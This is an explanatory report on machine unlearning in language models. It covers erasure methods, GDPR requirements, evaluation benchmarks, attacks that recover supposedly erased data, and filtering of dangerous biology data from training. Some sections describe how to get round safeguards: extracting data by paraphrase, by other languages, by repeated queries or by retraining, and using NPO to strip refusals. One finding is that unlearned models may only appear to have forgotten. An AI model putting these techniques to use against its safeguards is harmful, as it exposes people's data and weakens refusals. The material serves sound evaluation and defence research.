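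the distribution of U(θ, F) = the distribution of A(D without F)

Here D is the training data, F is the part to forget, A is the training procedure, θ is the existing weights and U is the unlearning method. The definition compares distributions because two training runs on identical data produce different weights by chance. The method therefore only has to produce each possible model with the same probability as retraining without F would.

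Retraining without the deleted records works on any model as long as the developer still has the rest of the data, and it guarantees that those records had no influence on the new weights. But the developer of the smaller Apertus model would have to process 15 trillion tokens again and repeat the fine-tuning to remove the influence of one line in a directory.

Developers can spread the cost of retraining by collecting erasure requests and retraining once without any of the records involved. This would add almost nothing to the costs of a company that already trains a new model every year, but a person might wait a year for an erasure that the law expects within months. Copies of an older open-weight model would also stay in circulation. Borkar and colleagues also found that models retrained without some people's email addresses leaked other people's.

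### Exact methods that retrain less

A developer who expects erasure requests can organize training so that each request affects only part of it. The best-known method, SISA, dates from 2021. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) summarizes it as a way to confine retraining to the affected components. The developer splits the data into parts called shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers. When a request arrives, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained the record to be erased.

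With 20 shards, one record means retraining 5% of the system. The advantage shrinks quickly because random requests land in different shards. A given shard escapes one request with probability 19/20, so the share that the developer has to retrain after k requests is, on average:

1 − (19/20)^k

Twenty requests would mean retraining 64% of the system, and 100 would mean retraining more than 99%. One person's request can also affect several shards. If five directories list the person's phone number and the pages were assigned to shards at random, that request means retraining about 23% of the system. Keeping all of a person's records in one shard would prevent this, but the developer would have to know which records belonged to that person.

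Sharding is also a bad fit for large language models. If 15 trillion tokens are split among 20 models, each learns from 750 billion. Under the original fit of DeepMind's 2022 scaling law, this would raise the loss of an 8-billion-weight model by about 0.11, roughly six times the increase from halving the data. Combining the models' outputs would offset some of that increase, but the developer would have to run all 20 models for every answer.

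Abdullah X tested a different approach, which keeps a single model and logs its training in enough detail to repeat it. The log lists which examples the program used at each step, the random seed and the learning rate, and the developer regularly saves a copy of the model. When an erasure request arrives, the developer loads the last copy saved before the record first appeared in training, then repeats the rest of the training with the record replaced by a blank that has zero weight.

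In the largest test, Abdullah X deleted a random 5% of the examples (1,013 of 20,256) and repeated the training of Pythia 2.8B without them. The result matched a separate reference run exactly in all 2,775,208,960 of the model's parameters. The log took up 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one saved copy of the model and its training state.

The exact replay took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the original training (3,183 seconds), because one of the deleted examples had appeared near the beginning. This will usually happen when the deleted records are scattered through the training run. If m records are placed at random, they divide the run into m + 1 stretches of equal average length, and the developer can skip only the stretch before the first record. On average, the developer must therefore repeat about m/(m + 1) of the run, even with a saved copy from exactly the right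 point.

| Random records to remove | Retrained with 20 shards | Repeated with a replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 5 | 23% | 83% |
| 20 | 64% | 95% |
| 100 | 99% | 99% |

Replay is faster when the records to be erased appear late in training. In a test with a smaller model, removing 203 examples from the last part of training required repeating only 41% of the run. A developer could therefore save time by placing the data most likely to draw erasure requests, such as text from its own users, at the end.

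Both methods require preparation before training starts, so neither can help with a model that already exists. Abdullah X's experiments began with finished models and recorded only additional training on a single graphics processor, so the guarantee covers the examples in that training but nothing the models had learned earlier. Pretraining a large model takes thousands of processors working together, and nobody has shown that a replay would be exact under those conditions.

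Even exact erasure can have more than one result. When Abdullah X closed the gaps left by deleted examples instead of filling them with blanks, training on the same remaining data produced different weights. Both models were trained without the person's records, and the GDPR gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

### Approximate unlearning

Most research on erasing data from language models uses a method that takes less computation than retraining: fine-tuning the existing model until it behaves as though it had never seen the data. For simpler kinds of model, some of these methods come with a proof that the result is statistically close to a retrained model. Bogen and colleagues note that nearly all such proofs are for models that sort things into categories and do not apply directly to models that write text.

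The usual approach combines two aims in one formula:

L = L_forget + λ × L_retain

The program adjusts the model's weights to minimize L. The term L_forget falls as the model loses the unwanted content, and L_retain rises if the model gets worse on other text. The number λ sets how much L_retain counts toward L.

Gradient ascent, the oldest of the three main methods, runs training in reverse. Let x be the words before the phone number, y the number itself, and π(y | x) the probability that the model gives to y after x. Then:

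L_forget = average of log π(y | x) over the data to forget

Normal training raises this probability and gradient ascent lowers it, but the formula has no end point. Each halving of the probability reduces L_forget by the same amount, whether the model goes from one half to a quarter or from one in a billion to one in two billion. The program therefore keeps lowering the probability long after the number can no longer be extracted, and the model's other abilities can collapse. Gradient ascent also treats every word in y alike. If the example is a whole sentence, the program makes "her number is" less probable along with the digits.

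Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a brake. It compares the current probability with π₀(y | x), the probability that the original model gave:

L_forget = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β × log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)])

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β is a positive constant that the developer chooses. At the start the two probabilities are equal, so NPO pushes exactly as hard as gradient ascent. With β = 1, the push falls to 18% of its initial strength when the number is ten times less probable than at the start, and to 2% when it is a hundred times less probable.

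NPO has to be balanced against the retain term. In experiments that Xu, Du and colleagues review, researchers had a model forget facts about fictional authors. Increasing the retain term's weight improved both the forgetting and the model's other answers up to a point, but increasing it further made the model forget less.

Representation misdirection (RMU) works inside the model. As a model reads, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which later layers use to choose the next word. RMU scrambles this list for unwanted text:

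L = average over text to forget of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α × average over text to keep of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

In this formula, h(x) is the representation in one chosen layer and h₀(x) is what the original model produced there. The vector u points in a fixed random direction, and c sets its length. The first term pulls the representation of unwanted text towards this meaningless target, which leaves the later layers without useful information. The second term, weighted by α, keeps the representation of other text where it was, but only for the kinds of text that the developer includes. Researchers have used RMU mainly against dangerous knowledge, where the unwanted content is a whole subject rather than one line.

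All three methods need only a short round of fine-tuning, but none guarantees that the information has left the weights. *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) argues that gradient ascent, although designed to remove information, mostly suppresses it. The paper points to experiments on a model that had learned about invented authors and then unlearned some of them. The model's representations of questions about the unlearned authors formed a separate cluster, whereas real forgetting should have made them resemble its representations of questions about authors it had never been trained on. The model also failed at ordinary questions when researchers placed them next to questions about unlearned authors. It had apparently learned to detect the unlearned subject and respond as if it had no information about it.

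This evidence comes mostly from small artificial datasets, but it fits the formula for gradient ascent, which rewards the model for giving wrong answers when x appears. Recognizing x is one way to do that. Trying to recover supposedly erased information is a more direct test of erasure.

Xu, Du and colleagues warn that when a developer receives a steady stream of requests, later updates can bring back what earlier ones removed, or gradually weaken the model's abilities. They also cite work in which comparing a model from before and after unlearning revealed what had been removed. Anyone can make this comparison if the developer publishes both sets of weights, so erasing a phone number from an open-weight model could draw attention to the number.

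### Output filters

The last option is to leave the weights unchanged and filter the chatbot's answers. A filter compares each answer with a list of blocked details and removes any match before the user sees it. It can also check questions or instruct the model not to discuss a certain person. Developers can set up a filter within hours, add new requests without changing the old ones, and undo mistakes easily. The filter barely affects the model's other answers.

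A simple filter for ten-digit numbers will miss a number written out in words or in another language. A broader one that blocks the owner's name will also block answers about everyone else who shares it. The filter also needs a record of what to block, so the developer must keep the number that its owner wants erased. Bogen and colleagues mention an earlier case of this problem. To stop intimate images from spreading without consent, Facebook asked the people in them to upload the images to a separate tool so that it could recognize copies.

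Suppression is of little use for an open-weight model, because anyone can run the model without the filter. The same problem arises under the Council's draft rule on leftover sensitive data.

### Why removal and suppression are different goals

Bogen and colleagues argue that much of the confusion about unlearning comes from using one word for two goals. Removal eliminates the data's influence on the weights, while suppression only stops the content from appearing in outputs. A filter can hide a phone number that the weights still retain. Even if a developer removes every record of a detail, the model may still produce it.

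Bogen and colleagues illustrate this with a phone number, which a model could put together from its general knowledge of numbers. That is possible but hardly a practical concern, since a random guess would almost never be right. Their argument is much stronger for details a model can infer, such as email addresses that follow a company's pattern. A model may also infer someone's health if a user supplies the person's age and address and the model has learned from the records of similar people. Retraining without that person's data would not prevent this.

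The image generator CommonCanvas, for example, was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse, so its training data left out Disney's own pictures of Mickey Mouse. The model can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse because the data included people's holiday photos from places like Disney World.

A developer can't delete a general idea from a model the way they would delete a record. To remove Spider-Man from an image model, they could delete all the official pictures from the training data, but photos of children in Halloween costumes would remain. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue might work, but it would ruin the model for many other purposes. The developer would face the same choice if a politician asked them to remove a scandal. The news reports are easy to find, but the story also appears in jokes, court records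 and articles about the politician's successor.

Removing the records is still the remedy when someone objects to a company using their data for training at all. Bogen and colleagues accept that, in that case, what the model can still infer from other people's data may not matter. Someone who wants strangers to stop calling cares about what the model outputs. A developer should therefore ask which harm the request is about before choosing a method.

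The law may not require perfect erasure, which is the best reply to all these difficulties. Bogen and colleagues themselves expect judges and regulators to ask whether a developer took reasonable steps to remove the data and suppress related outputs, and not to impose huge fines because a model still produces something similar. The law on search engines gives this view some support. The EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide links from searches for a person's name, but not necessarily to delete the information from its own storage. Ren and colleagues likewise think suppression may be enough in many commercial products.

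The GDPR's wording is stricter. Article 17 requires an organisation to erase personal data "without undue delay". It mentions reasonable steps only for a separate duty, which is to tell others about the erasure request if they hold data the organisation has made public. Whether a filter is enough therefore depends on whether the model's weights count as personal data. If the weights are anonymous, the developer need only delete the person's data from the dataset, and a filter is an extra precaution. If they are not, a developer that only adds a filter still holds the data it was supposed to erase.

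Even then, deleting the whole model, a remedy regulators sometimes seek for unlawful training, would be out of proportion to one person's request. A sensible standard for a chatbot would be to delete the phone number from the dataset and block it in outputs within the legal deadline, then leave it out when training the next model. Blocking outputs is not an option for an open-weight model, which is a reason to filter such data much more carefully before training.

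### What developers do in practice

The large developers' published procedures mainly cover model outputs. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes the right as a way to ask the company to keep certain personal information out of ChatGPT's responses. Applicants do not need an account, but they must prove their identity, link to chats in which the information appears and explain why it is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. OpenAI does not promise to retrain the model or change its weights.

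OpenAI then weighs the person's privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest, much as a search engine does. It considers whether the person has a role in public life, how old and sensitive the information is, and whether it concerns a child. The owner of the private phone number therefore has a strong case, while the celebrity with the well-known birthday has a weak one. OpenAI says it cannot independently investigate disputed facts, so people who object to false ChatGPT output about them have to supply the evidence against it.

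Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is more explicit about the technical limits. It says it does not link personal data in its training material to specific individuals, which limits its ability to find one person's data. People can send it the prompt and a screenshot of a response that contains their details, and it will consider the case under local law. Like OpenAI, it may decline, for example if there is a public interest in the information.

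Google (2024) told users of its Gemini apps that they might have a right to object to the use of their data or to have inaccurate personal data in responses corrected. Google (2026) still lists both options on the same page.

None of the three companies describes machine unlearning as part of its procedure. Ren and colleagues looked for a commercial product that offered it in 2025 and found none. The companies do take steps before any request arrives. OpenAI, for example, says it removes personal identifiers from training data where possible and trains its models to decline when someone asks for a private person's address or contact details.

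These procedures suit people who have already seen the chatbot reveal something about them. The owner of the phone number would first have to think of asking ChatGPT for it, and ChatGPT might refuse even if the number is in the weights. A test like Staufer's could show whether the number is there, but it requires the model's probabilities for many test sentences, which the developer can get far more easily than the person making the request.

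## Testing whether erased information is gone

Suppose a developer uses machine unlearning to erase the private phone number, then asks the chatbot for it and gets a refusal. Another question or further training could still recover the number, so the refusal doesn't show that it is gone. A proper test compares the unlearned model with a model trained without the number, which is what erasure should produce.

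The correct score on a test for erased information is usually not zero, because a model can guess some facts from a person's name alone. If the unlearned model gives such a guess a far lower probability than the name alone would justify, anyone who can see the probabilities can tell that the developer suppressed something about that person.

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, measure the distance from this ideal as

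d = average over test questions of ‖prediction of the unlearned model − prediction of the retrained model‖²

Unlearning achieves "retrain equivalence" if the difference d between the unlearned model and a model retrained without the erased data is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε. As *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) points out, retraining a modern language model just for this comparison is too expensive, so researchers use smaller substitutes.

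### TOFU and MUSE

Researchers usually fine-tune a model on new text instead, because training a second model without part of that text then takes little compute. TOFU, a benchmark from 2024, uses 200 invented authors, each with a biography and 20 questions and answers. Researchers fine-tune one model on all the authors and another on, say, only 180 of them (the retain set). They then make the first model unlearn the other 20 (the forget set) and compare the two models. According to *FAME* (2025), none of the algorithms first tested on TOFU deleted everything in the forget set without making the model worse.

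MUSE, also from 2024, tests methods on real books and news, including BBC articles published after August 2023. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) lists its six criteria: verbatim memory, knowledge of the content, privacy leakage, retained ability, and how well a method works on large forget sets and repeated requests. Most methods only partly reduced memorization on MUSE, and they considerably damaged the rest of the model.

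The two benchmarks and their successors share a set of measures:

| Measure | What the tester records |
|---|---|
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | How closely the model's answer follows the wording of the true answer |
| Truth ratio | How probable the model finds false answers, compared with a paraphrase of the true one |
| Extraction strength | How much of the true answer the tester must supply before the model completes the rest exactly |
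| Membership inference | Whether the model's probabilities reveal that a text was in the training data |
| Model utility | How well the model still answers questions about the retain set and general knowledge |

TOFU's main score, forget quality, compares the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models. Let F(t) be the share of forget-set questions on which a model's truth ratio is at most t. The test looks for the largest gap between the two curves:

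D = maximum over t of |F_unlearned(t) − F_retrained(t)|

*Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that forget quality is the probability that a gap this large would arise by chance if the two models did not differ. A high value is good, but it may only mean that the test had too few questions to detect a difference. To be significant at the usual 5% level, D has to exceed about 0.1 with 400 questions, but 0.4 with one author's 20 questions. Forget quality is therefore weakest for requests about one person, which make up most erasure requests under data protection law.

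A common version of membership inference scores a text by averaging the log-probabilities of its least probable tokens, since even these tend to be fairly probable if the model has trained on the text. The test then measures the chance that a random text from the forget set scores higher than a random text from outside it. A value of 0.5 means the scores don't distinguish the two groups. Erasure has failed if the value is far above 0.5, but also if it is far below, because the erased texts then stand out as unusually improbable.

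### Which measures to trust

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tested the tests. They trained 30 small models that had learned a tenth of TOFU's authors and 30 that had not, and checked how well twelve measures told the two groups apart. Then they took roughly 400 unlearned models, discarded those that were badly damaged or had not passed the measure in question, and put the rest under stress. They compressed the models, as companies often do to save memory, and briefly retrained them on the forget set. In the table, 0.5 in the first column is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect score throughout:

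| Measure | Tells the groups apart | Survives compression | Survives retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Word overlap | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Membership inference (simplest version) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Extraction strength did best overall. Word overlap, the easiest measure to compute, can understate or overstate how much a model retains. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model whose TOFU scores had dropped almost to zero, but which still answered "She mainly writes in English", the fact it was supposed to have lost. *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) shows that an answer can also count as remembered when it keeps the old sentence but gets the fact wrong. Both papers therefore use another language model to judge what the answer means.

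Researchers still used TOFU and MUSE in 2026, often with the corrected software from *OpenUnlearning*, but newer benchmarks fill some of the gaps. FaithUn has 664 basic questions, plus 1,992 paraphrases and 1,714 multi-step questions. RWKU tests the removal of knowledge about 200 real celebrities without supplying the texts to forget. This resembles a real request, although facts about a celebrity are a poor substitute for a private phone number. *RESTOR* (2024) trains a model on false information about well-known subjects, then checks whether unlearning restores what the model knew before.

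### A result that looks like success

Dorna and colleagues also compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU. Suppose a developer reports only the second and third columns of this table to an authority. The fourth column is the harmonic mean of those two, an average that stays low if either score is low:

| Model | Forgetting | Retained ability | Combined | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
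| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.003 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

Gradient difference (gradient ascent balanced by training on the retain set) and NPO both appear to forget more than a model that was never trained on the authors, which ought to make the authority suspicious. Without that comparison, gradient difference appears to perform best, and NPO looks even more attractive to a company because it forgets a good deal and loses almost no ability.

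The membership inference scores in the last column confirm the problem. The retrained model scores 1.00 and NPO scores 0.06, slightly worse than the model before any unlearning. NPO had probably made the true answers so unlikely that the erased authors stood out. SimNPO, a simplified variant, forgot about as much as retraining did and came much closer to passing.

A developer could easily make this mistake in good faith. The membership test needs a retrained model for comparison, so Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings using only the scores a real developer could obtain, which are forgetting and retained ability. They also warn that other ways of combining the scores change the ranking, and their stress tests show that membership inference is fragile. The results in the last column are therefore reason enough not to pass a method, though they don't prove leakage.

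Researchers often reward the same overshooting. *EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) marks the highest forgetting scores as the best. Its method gets a perfect forgetting score of 1.00 based on word overlap, while the retrained model in the same table gets 0.61.

### Information that comes back

Many tests read only the single most probable answer, but a chatbot normally picks its words partly at random. *Leak@k* (2025) asks how leakage grows when someone repeats a question. If each answer reveals the phone number with probability p, and the answers are independent, then

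P(at least one leak in k answers) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, a single attempt will probably find nothing, while 100 attempts will find the number 63% of the time.

Testers can also find remaining information by changing how they ask for it. Dorna and colleagues cite work in which simple paraphrases raised the scores of unlearned models tenfold. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning in one language may not carry over to others, so a chatbot that withholds an address in English may give it in German.

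Further training has produced the largest recoveries. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025), a model with 6 billion weights went through 100 successive erasure requests using gradient ascent. Its accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 9.1%, and brief training on that set brought it back to 80.0%. This may partly be ordinary learning, since the model was reading the erased texts again. But accuracy on the retain set, which had fallen from 65.5% to 6.2%, also recovered to 65.0%, although the recovery training did not include those texts. The model's abilities had evidently survived in the weights despite the drop in accuracy.

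*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that many recovery tests put information into the model and then count it as information they found there. A prompt can also add information. If a model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each prompt token can carry about 15 bits, so three tokens can encode a whole phone number. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues tuned a prompt on a model that had memorized a biology test. The same prompt then raised an ordinary model's score on that test from 39.9% to 53.8%.

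They also found a flaw in TOFU. Training a model on questions about some invented authors improved its answers about other, unrelated ones, so the questions must share patterns that help a model guess. The answer format can also affect whether information appears to be gone. After one attack, an unlearned model picked the right letter in 53.9% of multiple-choice questions but gave the right answer in its own words in only 26.3%.

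These objections weaken the evidence from recovery tests without a control. A fair test applies the same further training to the unlearned model and to one that never saw the data, then compares how fast they improve. Dorna and colleagues did this in their stress test. Their word-overlap score of 0.48 means that unlearned models regained the answers roughly twice as fast as the control. So at least on TOFU, much of the supposedly erased content was still in the models.

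### The best results for unlearning

Some recent methods do better. Rezaei and colleagues use checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. They take a checkpoint from before the model saw the unwanted data, train it on that data, and subtract the resulting change from the finished model:

new weights = final weights − α × (checkpoint after training on the data − checkpoint before)

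The number α sets the strength of the correction. On the TOFU and RESTOR benchmarks, the corrected models behaved more like a model that never saw the data than models produced by existing methods did. The approach still worked with checkpoints saved hundreds of billions of tokens earlier in training. Many developers already keep such checkpoints, so this may be the most practical advance so far.

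Repeated erasure requests are a harder problem, because simple gradient ascent can wreck a model after about 25 of them. *FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, FIT, that processed up to 300 requests in a row on models with up to 14 billion weights. FIT skips text that earlier requests have already covered, chooses a gentler or harsher algorithm for each request, and changes only the most relevant layers. The models kept their performance in mathematics and general knowledge, and the erased information was harder to recover than with rival methods. But the researchers used their own benchmark of synthetic data, and FIT compares each new request with earlier ones, so a developer would have to keep some record of the text people wanted erased.

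Lasting erasure may also be possible, but with some damage to what the model should retain. In one experiment in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, a method that updates only selected weights cut accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 27.8%, and training on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. But accuracy on the retain set fell by 14 points, and Xu, Yue and colleagues call the forgetting only "seemingly irreversible".

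Two other approaches come closer to retraining. A model treated with the method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) relearned TOFU answers more slowly than models treated with gradient ascent or NPO, but faster than a retrained one. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trains a new model from random weights to imitate the unlearned one. In its experiments, the new model trained for as many steps as the original, so the method saves little computation compared with retraining.

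### When matching a retrained model is impossible

Yu and colleagues proved that some methods cannot reach retrain equivalence in every case. Their proof concerns linear regression, where a model's predictions are its inputs X multiplied by its weights θ. Gradient ascent on k erased examples with answers y changes the weights at each step by

θ_new = θ + (2η/k) × Xᵀ(Xθ − y)

where η is the step size. Now take two models that learned the same two datasets in opposite orders, and call the difference between their weights Δ. Subtracting one update from the other cancels y, which leaves

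Δ after t steps = (I + M)^t × Δ at the start, with M = (2η/k) × XᵀX

I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and M enlarges the difference wherever the erased examples involve the weights. With one weight, one example (X = 1) and η = 0.05, each step multiplies the difference by 1.1, so after 50 steps it is 117 times as large. The predictions therefore move apart exponentially, and because a single retrained model can't stay close to both, at least one of the two must fail.

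The proof assumes that the model is linear and has more weights than it needs to fit the data, that training happens in stages, and that the unlearning method uses only the data to be erased and no information about the model's history. The divergence is guaranteed only after enough steps, and developers usually stop early to avoid wrecking the model. The theorem does not cover methods that train on retained data, which include most practical versions of gradient ascent and NPO. It also does not cover exact methods that prepare for erasure in advance.

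Experiments suggest that the problem extends to language models. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five models with 1 to 14 billion weights on four datasets: instructions, TOFU's fictional author profiles, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They placed the refusals first, second, third or last, kept the other three datasets in the same order, and then unlearned the refusals. Retraining without the refusals would have produced the same model in each case, so the four versions of a model should have ended up alike, but they diverged within a few steps of unlearning. For some models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics scores differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order.

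Unlearning was nearly always slowest when the model had just learned the material. Putting the data most likely to draw erasure requests at the end of training would therefore make approximate unlearning less effective, even though it would reduce the compute needed for Abdullah X's exact replay.

The result does not rule out unlearning in general, but it means a developer who wants to match a retrained model needs either retained data or records of training, such as the checkpoints Rezaei and colleagues use. An authority also should not accept a method just because it worked on another model, since the same method can succeed or fail depending on the order of training.

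### Damage to safe behaviour

Most benchmarks check whether a model has lost general abilities after erasure. Few check whether it still refuses harmful requests or whether its other answers now reveal somebody else's details. Borkar and colleagues found such leaks after deleting email addresses.

Earlier research had found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) examined whether unlearning could do something similar. The researchers set out to remove refusals in one area only, as a company might for a medical chatbot that has to answer questions other chatbots decline.

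They used two open-weight models with about 7 billion weights each, Mistral and Qwen. For each model, they collected its refusals of harmful requests in one area and used NPO to make those refusals less probable. This training used no harmful answers. They stopped it before scores on part of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell by 3%. They then measured how often the models refused harmful requests in seven areas and how often they refused harmless ones.

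In one experiment, the unlearning targeted refusals of cybersecurity requests. Mistral's refusal rate on those requests fell from 67% to 6%, and its refusal rate on general safety requests also fell, from 94% to 64%. Qwen's refusal rate on general safety requests fell less, from 98% to 91%. Targeting general safety refusals caused much wider damage. The table shows refusal rates in percent, with MMLU accuracy in the last row. "Repaired" models were also trained during unlearning on refusals from the other areas and on harmless examples.

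| Area | Mistral before | Mistral after | Mistral repaired | Qwen before | Qwen after | Qwen repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety (target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 | 98.0 | 18.3 | 16.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 | 93.0 | 13.0 | 55.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 | 100.0 | 62.0 | 70.0 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 71.0 | 83.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 37.5 |
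| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 7.0 | 12.3 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Harmless requests | 42.0 | 34.5 | 38.0 | 51.5 | 10.5 | 18.0 |
| MMLU accuracy | 59.1 | 58.0 | 58.2 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 70.2 |

A developer who checked only MMLU would have seen almost no change, even though Mistral's refusals in the privacy test fell by two thirds. The repair worked well for Mistral's cybersecurity refusals but only partly for most other areas. Fine-tuning the models on harmful answers, a better-known way to remove refusals, caused similar side effects.

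Mushtaq and colleagues looked for an explanation in an early layer of Mistral. There, the internal pattern for general safety resembled those of all the other areas, while the pattern for cybersecurity mainly resembled that for general safety. The damage likewise spread to the areas with similar patterns. This explanation is plausible but weakly supported, because the comparison covers only two targets.

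"Misalignment" may be too strong a word, because Mushtaq and colleagues measured refusals rather than malice. Qwen also stopped refusing most of the harmless requests it used to decline, so it seems to have lost much of its general tendency to refuse. That would still be bad for someone whose stalker is asking the questions.

The researchers deliberately erased refusals, so the study does not show that erasing personal data makes models less safe. Erasing personal data could also weaken refusals, though. Suppose a user asks a developer to erase a logged conversation in which the chatbot declined to reveal someone's address. Gradient ascent on the whole text would lower the probability of the refusal along with the rest of the conversation. A developer should therefore erase only the personal details and test refusals afterwards.

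### What a regulator could ask for

Xu, Du and colleagues, in their survey of machine unlearning, propose six kinds of evidence, which an authority could turn into questions about the phone number:

| Evidence | Question for the developer |
|---|---|
| Efficacy | Is the number now about as hard to obtain as from a model that never saw it? |
| Specificity | Are answers about other people unchanged, with no new leaks? |
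| Utility | Does the model keep its abilities and its refusals? |
| Robustness | Does the number stay hidden under paraphrase, repeated questions, other languages, compression and further training? |
| Persistence | Is it still gone after the next update? |
| Completeness | Did the developer also delete it from datasets, saved chats and search indexes? |

Refusals are an addition to their list. In their scheme, the developer sets the thresholds before testing and must meet them in every test, so one serious leak means failure even if the average result is good. If a test is missing, the claim remains unproven. Feng and colleagues would also have testers state how much information each attack puts into the model and report results for several answer formats.

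Repeating all these tests for each erasure request would be disproportionate. A developer could test its erasure method once per model. It could add records about invented people to the training data, erase some of them from the model, and compare the result with a smaller model trained without the erased records. Each request would then need only a few checks on that person's details. An open-weight model needs stricter tests of whether further training brings erased information back, because anyone can train it further.

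The EDPB's 2024 test for anonymous models comes closest to an official standard, but it sets no numerical threshold for an "insignificant" likelihood of extraction and gives no procedure for testing an unlearned model. It is unclear whether any national authority has gone further. Researchers have not settled the matter either. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) still calls for clear standards of evaluation and governance.

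## Removing dangerous knowledge by limiting training data

Unlearning often leaves the unwanted content in the weights, where further training can bring it back. A developer can avoid that problem by finding the content and removing it before training. Data minimization law has a different aim, but the basic step is the same one that keeps phone numbers out of a model. Several research teams have now applied this step to dangerous knowledge, mainly in biology.

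### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Some models learned from ordinary data and others from data without dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. Most of the team worked at EleutherAI, a research group, or at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Of the 550 billion tokens used to train each model, the first 500 billion came from about 410 million web documents and the last 50 billion from a mixture that included many scientific papers.

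The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote. The questions cover subjects related to weapons knowledge, such as laboratory work with viruses, rather than weapons knowledge itself. The answers are fairly harmless, but a model that doesn't know them is unlikely to know the more dangerous material.

The filter first searches every document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from 15,231 papers on the subjects to be removed. Any document containing at least two of these terms goes to a small classifier, which selects the ones to discard. More than nine in ten documents never reach the classifier, so filtering added only 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

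What O'Brien and colleagues call the strong filter leaves out the classifier and discards everything the term search flags. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in the final mixture. The filtered models still trained on 550 billion tokens, since they read a little of the remaining text twice. The table gives scores in percent:

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Two-stage filter |
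|---|---|---|---|
| Biology test, multiple choice | 42.97 | 35.37 | 35.25 |
| Biology test, each answer scored separately | 36.34 | 24.44 | 25.74 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 44.92 | 43.21 | 43.91 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.44 | 75.73 | 78.35 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.08 | 47.29 | 51.81 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 55.75 | 55.90 | 55.41 |

Random guessing scores 25% on both biology tests, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions. For the multiple-choice version, O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone. The other version gives the model each option separately, and a program compares the probabilities the model assigns to them.

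With the options hidden, the strong filter brought the model down to the level of guessing. In the multiple-choice version it removed less than half of the score above guessing:

(42.97 − 35.37) / (42.97 − 25) = 0.42

Some of what remains may be skill at ruling out implausible options. The team also checked whether the filtered model scored lower only because it had less practice with multiple-choice tests. Extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of both a filtered and an unfiltered model by about two points, so the gap between them remained.

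O'Brien and colleagues saw no damage to unrelated abilities. MMLU scores fell by 1.7 points under the strong filter, but the benchmark includes questions on biology and virology, where some loss is expected. The two-stage model gained almost five points on LAMBADA. A biology filter is unlikely to have caused that gain, so differences of a point or two between these models mean little.

### How long the ignorance lasts

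A safeguard for an open-weight model has to keep working after the people who download the model train it further. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous text. The two methods did about equally well on the ordinary biology tests. But further training on harmless, unrelated text soon undid circuit breaking, while filtering remained as effective as before.

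The filtered models also resisted deliberate retraining on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. That is still only about 0.06% of the text the models had learned from, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that it isn't much in absolute terms. A later estimate puts the computing cost of reversing the filter at under $100.

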